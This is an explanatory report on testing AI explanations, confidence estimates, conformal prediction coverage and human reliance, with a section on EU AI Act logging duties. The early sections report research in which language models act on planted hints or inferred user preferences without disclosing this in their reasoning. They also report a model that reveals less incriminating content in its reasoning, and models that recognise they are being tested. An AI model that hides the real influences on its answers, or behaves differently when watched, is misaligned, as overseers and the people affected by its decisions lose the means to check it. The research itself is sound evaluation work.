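- The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification for it. Testers can plant a hint and see whether the reasoning admits its influence.
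- The model needs the extra computation that comes with writing, but the words do not reflect that computation. Testers can cut or alter the reasoning and see whether the answers get worse as expected.
- The model hides information in its choice or order of words. Testers can reword the reasoning and see whether performance drops.

In a hint test, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Anthropic ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025, using six types of hint and including its own model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%.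 Unfaithful reasoning was longer than faithful reasoning, so length does not indicate faithfulness. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another claimed to come from a stolen answer key. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 70% of these. The rate ranged from 36%, when the hint claimed that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation, to 79% for the stolen key.

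These rates depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. Young mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. An alternative procedure first searched for telltale phrases, such as a reference to the professor, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three other language models.

| Model | Acknowledged the hint, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | According to phrase search and panel |
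|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models under the phrase search and seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 is the judge. The search counts any mention of the professor as acknowledgment, even if the response then presents the answer as independently reached. DeepSeek-R1's 75% is nearly twice the figure from Anthropic's experiment, a difference Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a more generous definition of acknowledgment. A single published percentage for "faithfulness" therefore means little without knowing which hints and which judge were used.

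The people affected by a decision often see only the final answer. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt required the models to select exactly one answer, so they had little reason to discuss the hint again. Whatever the cause, a bank that stores only the final answer would lose most of the evidence of the hint.

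Two objections limit what hint tests prove. The 2025 paper *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that the small models it tested could reason faithfully without naming the hint, and that searching for words can be misleading.

An explanation that doesn't mention a hint is incomplete, but the steps it describes may still have contributed to the answer. Mayne and colleagues add that hints change newer models' answers less often, leaving testers fewer cases to examine. They quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledged that it had no viable dedicated test of faithful reasoning. In the open models Young tested, however, hints still changed between 20% and 45% of answers.

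In practice, an influence on a model's answer is more likely to come from a retrieved email than from the question itself. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 open models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. They planted signs of the user's leanings in either the user's message or a software tool's output. Some signs were plain summaries of the user's views, and others were raw emails or browsing histories from which the model had to infer them. The researchers counted an answer only if it followed the planted preference and the same model had taken no firm position without it. They then checked whether the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer, a stricter standard than mentioning the user's views.

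All 15 models stated this decision less often when the preference came through a tool and when they had to infer it. The gap in disclosure between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. A system prompt that asked models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap for seven of them, but in some cases only because they disclosed preferences in the user's message less often.

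If a bank's language model reads internal emails alongside an applicant's file, and one email reveals a branch manager's dislike of self-employed applicants, the model may act on that dislike without writing that it did so. The tests used opinion questions and open models, so they don't show how often this would happen in lending. They show that passing a test with hints in the user's message can't replace a test with retrieved documents.

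The newest commercial models may be harder to check in this way. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Davies and Bearman found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publishes a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some, but the two companies measure different things.

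### Stated confidence against actual accuracy

Confidence estimates are easier to test than explanations because the tester can check whether each answer is right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to answer 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and state the probability that each answer was right. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong.

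Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among the four options and always giving 25% confidence. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. More reasoning generally helped. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one.

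The Brier score rewards knowledge as well as calibration. Someone who guesses at random on four-option questions and reports 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.1875, which is worse than a knowledgeable model that is slightly overconfident. A score above 0.1875 is a clear failure, because random guesses reported at 25% confidence would have scored better.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compares stated confidence with accuracy in 11 models from several suppliers, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan before testing. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic problems and underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

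To separate difficulty from subject matter, the researchers asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models then stated the chance that their guess was correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers used US life tables to find the true probability for each guess. For the one-year range, the models stated 34% on average, when the true figure was about 10%. Across the whole task, models built to reason at length had an average calibration error of 4 percentage points, compared with 15 for the others.

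Stated confidence is harder to correct because its error varies with the difficulty of the task. Suppose the bank adjusts its model's stated confidence using several hundred short, simple employment contracts, on which that confidence was too low. The adjustment will also raise the model's confidence on long, ambiguous contracts, where it was probably already too high. The bank needs checked examples of both kinds of contract, and ideally a separate correction for each.

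Confidence estimates can also help sort cases when the percentages are wrong. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometry and estimate its chance of settling each one, which had to be at least 50%. After removing 13 in an audit, they asked it to settle the rest. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one would have had the higher estimate about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A bank could use such estimates to decide which cases a person should see first, but not to tell anyone how likely an answer is to be right.

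There is less evidence on computed confidence. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which the stated confidence of models tuned on human feedback could be more reliable than their underlying probabilities. This is a reason to test both where possible rather than assume the probabilities are more accurate.

### Coverage at another hospital or in a later year

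These confidence tests all use a fixed set of questions, but the cases a deployed system handles change. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested how such changes affect image classifiers by adding increasing amounts of blur, noise and other distortion to photographs. Accuracy fell, and confidence did not fall enough to match. Temperature scaling, which had worked well on clean images, helped less as the distortion grew, while ensembles generally performed best.

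More recent tests measure the coverage of conformal prediction sets after a real change of place or time. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* tested a system for grading diabetic eye disease on a second collection of images. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion 2 Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* did the same with photographs of skin lesions from different devices. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, tested chronic kidney disease models from a hospital in India on data from one in Boston. Outside medicine, Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, calibrated eight supply-chain classifiers on data from February to July 2020 and tested them on the following months of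 the COVID-19 pandemic. The target coverage in each case was 90%.

| Task | Coverage on data like the calibration data | Coverage after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease, one network and scoring rule | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Skin lesions | 90.4% | 84.2% |
| Kidney disease, five models | 80–98% | 21–25% |
| Supply chains, eight tasks | 84–100% | 12–100% |

The kidney result comes from an extreme stress test. The Boston group had only 97 patients, and seven of the 24 inputs were missing for all of them, so Eniolade filled these in with typical values from India. The models could no longer tell sick patients from healthy ones, but the prediction sets gave little sign of this. Logistic regression gave each patient a prediction set with only one answer, which was right for 24% of them. The same share of patients had the disease, so the model may have labelled everyone as ill.

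In the skin-lesion test, changes in the sets did provide some warning, as their average size rose from 1.56 to 1.89 conditions and the share listing a single condition fell from 51% to 26%. A hospital could notice such a change within days, before it knows any diagnoses. But stable set sizes do not prove that coverage is stable, as the results for the kidney models show.

Lee's eight tasks went through the same disruption, but their loss of coverage ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points. Standard tests for distribution shift flagged all eight, so they could not separate the harmless cases from the severe ones. A model's reliance on a single input, measured by that input's share of the total Shapley values, was a better warning sign. The three worst failures all came from models in which one input had more than 47% of the total. This is a promising use for attributions, but the rule also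 flagged a task that lost almost no coverage, and it worked poorly for random forests and neural networks.

Correcting for the shift is harder than detecting it. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* tested four conformal procedures on pancreatic cancer samples from another group of patients, with a target of 95% coverage. None achieved more than about 85%, even with an explicit correction for the change in inputs. Recalibrating on local data works better. In *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026), a study of deaths from sepsis, coverage varied widely across four new groups of patients but came close to the 90% target after calibration on each group's own outcomes. Mehrtens and colleagues also found that local calibration restored coverage on their tumour images. A hospital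 adopting a system from elsewhere should therefore plan to label its own cases before it trusts any stated coverage.

Coverage sometimes stays high over time. In *Posterior Communicating Artery Aneurysm Microsurgery*, a threshold set on earlier patients gave coverage of 91 to 93% on up to 123 patients from a later period, and most prediction sets contained a single class. With so few patients, though, chance alone could shift coverage by several percentage points.

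### From test data to a live system

In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) predicted deaths in intensive care from 106,488 records at 82 US hospitals. They compared patients with and without a particular measurement on record. When they used one threshold for all patients, coverage in the worse group missed the 90% target by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points. Calibrating each group separately reduced the gap to between 1.7 and 2.6 points.

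These figures pool patients from all the test hospitals. When the researchers examined each hospital separately, the improvement shrank for all three types of model, and for one of them the separate thresholds did slightly worse than the single one. Pooling allows errors at different hospitals to cancel out. If the target is 90% and coverage is 80% at one hospital and 100% at another of the same size, the pooled figure meets the target even though patients at the first hospital get twice as many misses as promised. Pooling also gives more weight to hospitals where a group is common. A good average across 82 hospitals therefore doesn't show what coverage patients at a new hospital will get.

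Language models can complicate testing in a way that a kidney model does not, because they sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Gema and colleagues found signs of this in 14% of Kimi K2.6's responses when the user's message stated the preference openly, although the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of the 15 models. They removed these responses from their main results. Responses in which a model recognised the test but did not mention it would remain in the data, and that model might behave differently with real applicants.

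A failed test is strong evidence against a general claim. The eye-disease result alone refutes any claim that a 90% prediction set keeps 90% coverage wherever a clinic uses it. A passed test supports a much narrower conclusion, because the tester chose the change and knew the right answers. In a live system, the bank does not know the right answers in advance, and no researcher planted the influences on its language model. The bank could rerun an application without the branch manager's email to see whether the decision changes, but it would have reason to do so only if someone already suspected the email.

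## Experiments with people who use explanations and confidence estimates

The loan officer who receives a recommendation is the person best placed to notice that it is bad. Before a bank shows officers explanations or confidence figures, it needs to know whether they decide better with them than with the score alone. Researchers test this by randomly assigning people to different displays, so that the groups differ in skill only by chance, and comparing their decisions.

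### Better decisions or more agreement

Accuracy alone can mislead, because an explanation can raise it without making people better at spotting the model's errors. Suppose a model recommends the right decision for 80 of 100 applicants, and an officer follows 80% of its recommendations, whether they are right or wrong. The officer decides 68 cases correctly, 64 by following right recommendations and 4 by rejecting wrong ones. If a persuasive explanation makes the officer follow 95% of all recommendations, the total rises to 77. To beat the 80 that the model would get alone, the officer has to reject wrong recommendations more often than right ones. Following 95% of the right recommendations but only half of the wrong ones would give 86.

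Researchers count how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice separately, and call following wrong advice over-reliance. To measure over-reliance, they often have to include wrong advice deliberately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reported a benefit from explanations, but all the advice participants saw was correct, so they could improve their accuracy only by agreeing with it more often.

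A careful experiment also separates the effect of AI advice from the effect of advice in general. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* had intensive-care doctors choose drug and fluid doses under four conditions: with patient data alone, information from other doctors, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation plus an explanation.

Many studies measure what users think of explanations but not whether the explanations improve their decisions. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, for example, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to use an explanation tool and rate it, and found that novices were more satisfied and trusting than experts. The choice of participants is another weakness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI and found that 20 used lay people or online crowd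 workers. About a third of the studies also simulated the AI.

Professionals also over-rely on AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. This 30% error rate may be far higher than a real product's, so the experiment measures how people respond to errors, not how often errors cause harm.

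### A biased model with its bias on display

Explanations are supposed to reduce over-reliance by showing people when a model produced its output for a bad reason. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

Each clinician read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with their test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Clinicians judged the first two cases without AI and six more with predictions from an AI model, a standard one for three cases and a deliberately biased one for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions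 alone.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the deliberately biased models, which gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The model's heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

Without AI, clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

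| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps may have had no effect. Even a benefit of 7 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. The Hospitalist reports that biased predictions without heat maps reduced accuracy mainly by lowering specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have.

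Sarah Jabbour told the same outlet that the team had expected clinicians to notice when the maps focused entirely on irrelevant areas. The participants were younger than average and answered an online survey, with no patient at risk. They were also not radiologists, who might have read the maps better. But a study cited in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found little benefit from heat maps among specialists either. Its 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with heat maps added, and the last gain was not statistically significant.

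### Results pooled across experiments

The results of a single experiment depend on its task and model, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between groups in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

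Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference, and the relative skill of people and AI mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person reduced accuracy compared with the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks. People alone were right 55% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

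The analysis recommends that researchers put less effort into explanations and confidence figures, which goes somewhat further than the evidence supports. It compares experiments that showed explanations with others that did not, and these experiments also differ in task, model and participants. A type of explanation that helps in one setting and harms in another could also show no effect on average.

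For their October 2026 update, in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and code 420 papers on generative AI. As before, people working with AI did better than people alone (a gain of 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (a loss of 0.35). This time, however, the gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. They call this result exploratory, and their checks of the agents' work covered only 30 papers at each step. As the loan example shows, explanations could produce such gains just by making people agree more often with a good model.

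### Prediction sets as an aid

Conformal prediction sets only list possible answers, so they give people less to be persuaded by. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 450 paid participants each did one of three tasks: recognising an object in a photograph, the emotion in an online comment, or the type of thing a name refers to. A third worked unaided, a third saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal set, which is shorter when the model is more confident. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often.

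Participants given conformal sets were more accurate than the other two groups on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they scored 59%, compared with 55% for those who always saw three answers. They also relied on the sets about as much as they should have, choosing an answer from the set 92% of the time when its stated coverage was 92%. But they saw the right answer after every trial, and a loan officer doesn't get feedback that quickly.

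The sets had no consistent effect on speed. They made people clearly faster at classifying names, but the unaided group was fastest at classifying emotions. The model's top answer was more accurate than people with sets on two of the three tasks, including emotions, where it was right 67% of the time.

A stricter test compares conformal sets with the model's top answer and confidence score, which a system can show without conformal prediction. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) randomly assigned 600 people to no help, the top answer with its score, the top ten answers with scores, or a conformal set. Each person labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Participants without help got about seven right, and the others got about ten.

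On hard but otherwise normal photographs, people were most accurate with short sets, at 74%, compared with 65% with ten answers and 56% with one, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. With long sets, accuracy fell to 53%. On easy photographs that the researchers had corrupted, people were most accurate with a single answer, at 90%, and least accurate with sets, at 80%. They took slightly longer with sets and ten-answer lists than with one answer or none. When people using sets chose wrongly, the right answer was in the set 60% of the time.

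A loan has only two outcomes, so a prediction set narrows the choice only if it contains just one of them. In the bank's example, an officer would see the same set, {repay, default}, whether the risk of default was 30% or 70%. An officer who sees a calibrated 30% can compare the expected loss with the expected profit. Prediction sets are more useful for diagnoses with many candidates. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) makes the related point that the best way for a decision maker to use a prediction set is not well defined.

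### Larger sets for some groups

Calibrating each group separately equalises coverage but gives larger prediction sets to groups for which the model is less accurate. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on 600 participants, who again did one of three tasks, one of which was to identify the emotion in recordings of female and male actors. The last two columns show how much the sets raised the odds of a correct answer compared with no help.

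| Calibration | Coverage gap between groups | Gap in average set size | Gain, female voices | Gain, male voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 3.9 points | 0.07 | 34% | 36% |
| Separate thresholds | 0.6 points | 0.71 | 43% | 12% |

Separate thresholds made coverage nearly equal but the benefit unequal. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. When participants guessed people's occupations from photographs, separate thresholds raised the odds of a right answer by 37% for photographs of younger people and lowered them by 9% for photographs of older people, though the decrease was not statistically significant.

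Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising set sizes across groups instead of coverage. However, if the model performs badly for a group, shortening that group's sets will make them miss the right answer more often. A hospital can avoid choosing between equal set sizes and equal coverage only by improving the model for that group. Until it does, it should monitor both coverage and the accuracy of its clinicians' final decisions for each group.

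### What people infer from wording and length

A language model's answer may come without a prediction set or confidence percentage, so people judge its reliability from the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, and asked them how likely each answer was to be right.

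When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' token probabilities were higher for the right one 75 to 78% of the time. Participants, who saw only the text, rated the right one higher about 60% of the time, not much better than chance.

Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wording also strongly affected trust, which was lowest for answers that began "I am not sure", higher for "I am somewhat sure" and highest for "I am sure". In an analysis of only the answers whose wording matched the model's computed confidence, people's trust followed accuracy more closely.

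But their own answers did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They could tell when to doubt the model but did not know the subject well enough to correct it. A loan officer who doubts a score has more options, such as asking for documents or referring the case.

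### Doctors working with language models

Specialists can often correct a model's errors, but having a model does not always help them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with a language model and 74% for those with only conventional resources, but the difference was not significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it.

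*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer benefit. In the study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases with scans. One group worked unaided, while the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12 percentage points more accurate than the unaided group and 7 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Those who saw the five diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate than the unaided group, but this difference was not statistically significant.

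Part of the advantage probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis. The researchers ran a separate analysis of the cases where its diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists scored 94% with the reasoning and 90% with the bare diagnosis, but the effect of the reasoning was not significant. The reasoning still had an advantage in another analysis, which used all cases and adjusted for GPT-4's errors.

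Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians find and correct a model's errors, but their data on wrong advice provide little support for this. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30% of the time with the reasoning and 31% without it. When they saw a list of diagnoses, they followed a wrong top diagnosis 80% of the time. These comparisons are rough because GPT-4 did not make the same errors in each format.

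In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians gave a diagnosis, could revise it after seeing a model's response, and could revise it again after seeing the model's reasoning. Biased responses often left their answers unchanged or made them worse, and here too, seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The estimates are very imprecise, and one odds ratio could be anywhere from about 6 to 5,900.

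Over-reliance may also occur in live conversation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from September 2026, tested an assistant that made suggestions while doctors were questioning a simulated patient, and reported signs of over-reliance.

### When each display can help

Prediction sets helped Cresswell's volunteers and heat maps did not help Jabbour's clinicians, but this does not show that uncertainty displays are better in general, because the models made different kinds of errors. Ordinary errors are more common on hard cases, where a good model is less confident and its prediction sets are longer. But a model with a planted bias, such as treating old age as a sign of pneumonia, can assign high confidence to its diagnosis, so a confidence figure might not have warned the clinicians. An explanation can in principle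 reveal the bad reason behind such a diagnosis, provided that someone recognises it as bad.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people also defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify. A loan officer can look up a missed payment in the credit file within a minute, but cannot check whether it should count for 20.8 percentage points. The bank should therefore link each reason to the entry it came from, and use the uncertainty estimate to decide which cases to check. This is a reasonable inference from the experiments, but none of them tested it on loan officers.

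Developers of explanation tools can object that the experiments tested poor displays. A heat map shows which area of an image influenced a model's output but not what the model inferred from it, and Jabbour herself says that clinicians have to understand an explanation before they can use it. In another study cited in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 118 non-experts understood counterfactual explanations better than two kinds of feature attribution. How people and AI divide the work may matter as much as the display, since Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments where each handled different parts of a task.

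The objection is reasonable for untested displays, but it does not justify the ones already in use. Jabbour's maps were unusually easy to fault because they highlighted areas unrelated to the disease, and a subtler bias would be harder to see. The study of counterfactuals measured understanding, trust and satisfaction, which can all rise without better decisions. A bank offered an improved display can test it on old loans with known outcomes, deliberately including some wrong recommendations and randomly assigning officers to work with or without the display.

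## What laws and standards require

A bank might have to give reasons to every applicant it refuses, even if it finds in such a test that explanations do not improve its officers' decisions. Some of these duties are binding law. Others come from supervisors' guidance, which describes good practice, or from technical standards, which companies usually adopt voluntarily.

### Automatic logs under the EU's AI Act

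The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Its main duties on records and explanations concern systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12*, an online copy of the provision, lists three purposes for these logs:

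- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may have changed substantially
- helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market
- helping the deployer monitor the system's operation

The purposes of logging listed in Article 12 of the EU AI Act do not include explaining a decision to the person it affected. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The article specifies no fields for a credit model, whereas the bank's record 48,213 had nine.

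Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs the organisation controls. If a supplier runs the credit model on its own servers and the bank stores only the scores, each must keep its own part of the record, and a later reviewer needs both parts.

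Six months is a short time to keep the logs of a loan decision, since a refused applicant may sue much later. Banks and other regulated financial institutions must keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires, so they may have to keep them longer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that providers must also keep the technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market. An investigator three years after a decision might therefore have the documentation of how the model works but no log of that decision.

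Authorities can demand the logs from the provider, but neither Article 12 nor Article 19 requires the logs to be tamper-evident. The hash chains and published roots described earlier are therefore optional under these articles.

### New dates, and a right that starts before its supporting duties

The logging duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the duties. According to the law firm Cooley, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date.

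| What applies | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Logging, retention and oversight duties for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Systems already in service before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A bank that puts its credit model into service in November 2027 could keep using it without the required logs as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The exemption could discourage improvements, and it raises the question of whether routine retraining counts as a significant design change.

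The last row of the table points to a gap between applicants' right to an explanation and the bank's duty to inform them. The Omnibus postpones three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 86, which contains the right, is in Chapter IX. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, a copy that predates the Omnibus, gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, and nothing in the new dates changes that. On this reading, applicants have had the right for four months. But the Omnibus did postpone Article 26, which requires the bank to tell applicants that it used a high-risk system, so they may not know that they can use the right until December 2027.

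A bank could reply that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk have been postponed. It could also rely on the exemption for older systems. The amended text does not clearly settle either point, so an applicant refused today has a stronger claim under the older European rights described below.

### Two draft standards for logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not specify what most logs must contain, and two standards are meant to provide the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging for AI systems. prEN 18229-1 is a European draft that builds on it and is designed for the AI Act. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that systems following it meet the corresponding legal requirements. Companies may comply in other ways, but must then show that their approach is sufficient.

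*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached the final-draft stage and the European one the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on it. The project page of DIN, the German standards body, already lists the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, but the German version is still a draft (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The European standard, prEN 18229-1, is due to be published on 30 May 2027, which would leave companies about six months before the duties begin.

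ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of the international standard, bases decisions about what to log mainly on risk. Events that trigger logging include software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, model drift and human intervention. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, the required log contents are mainly details of errors and how the system handled them, along with times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. Under the draft, logs "can" include outputs and decisions, but in a standard that word indicates a possibility, not a requirement. These logging rules are more useful to an engineer looking for a fault than to an applicant disputing a refusal that the software produced without error.

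CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* defines traceability, for the purposes of Article 12, as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be sufficient for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The definition does not mention the affected person. The model version would be hard to leave out of the logs, because nobody could check for a match without it.

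The European draft could also require providers to keep logs for longer than the six-month minimum. If a system could cause irreversible harm, its provider would have to keep logs until people can identify the harm and trace its cause. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, so a provider whose model might discriminate would have to consider that discrimination may take years to discover.

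### The right to an explanation in Europe

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system, has legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must provide the explanation, so a loan applicant, for example, can ask the bank without having to find out who built the model.

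Article 86 sets no deadline for the explanation and does not specify whether Shapley values, a counterfactual or a letter from the officer would be enough. It also does not require the bank to store what it told the applicant. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively. By that standard, the bank would have to mention at least the factors that decided the case and the officer's part in it.

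The right in Article 86 covers only systems in the Act's list of stand-alone uses, excluding critical infrastructure. If a medical device misreads a patient's scan, the patient has no claim under the article unless the system also falls under a listed use, such as emergency triage. The article also does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that this exception may limit the article's practical effect, since the GDPR contains an equivalent right.

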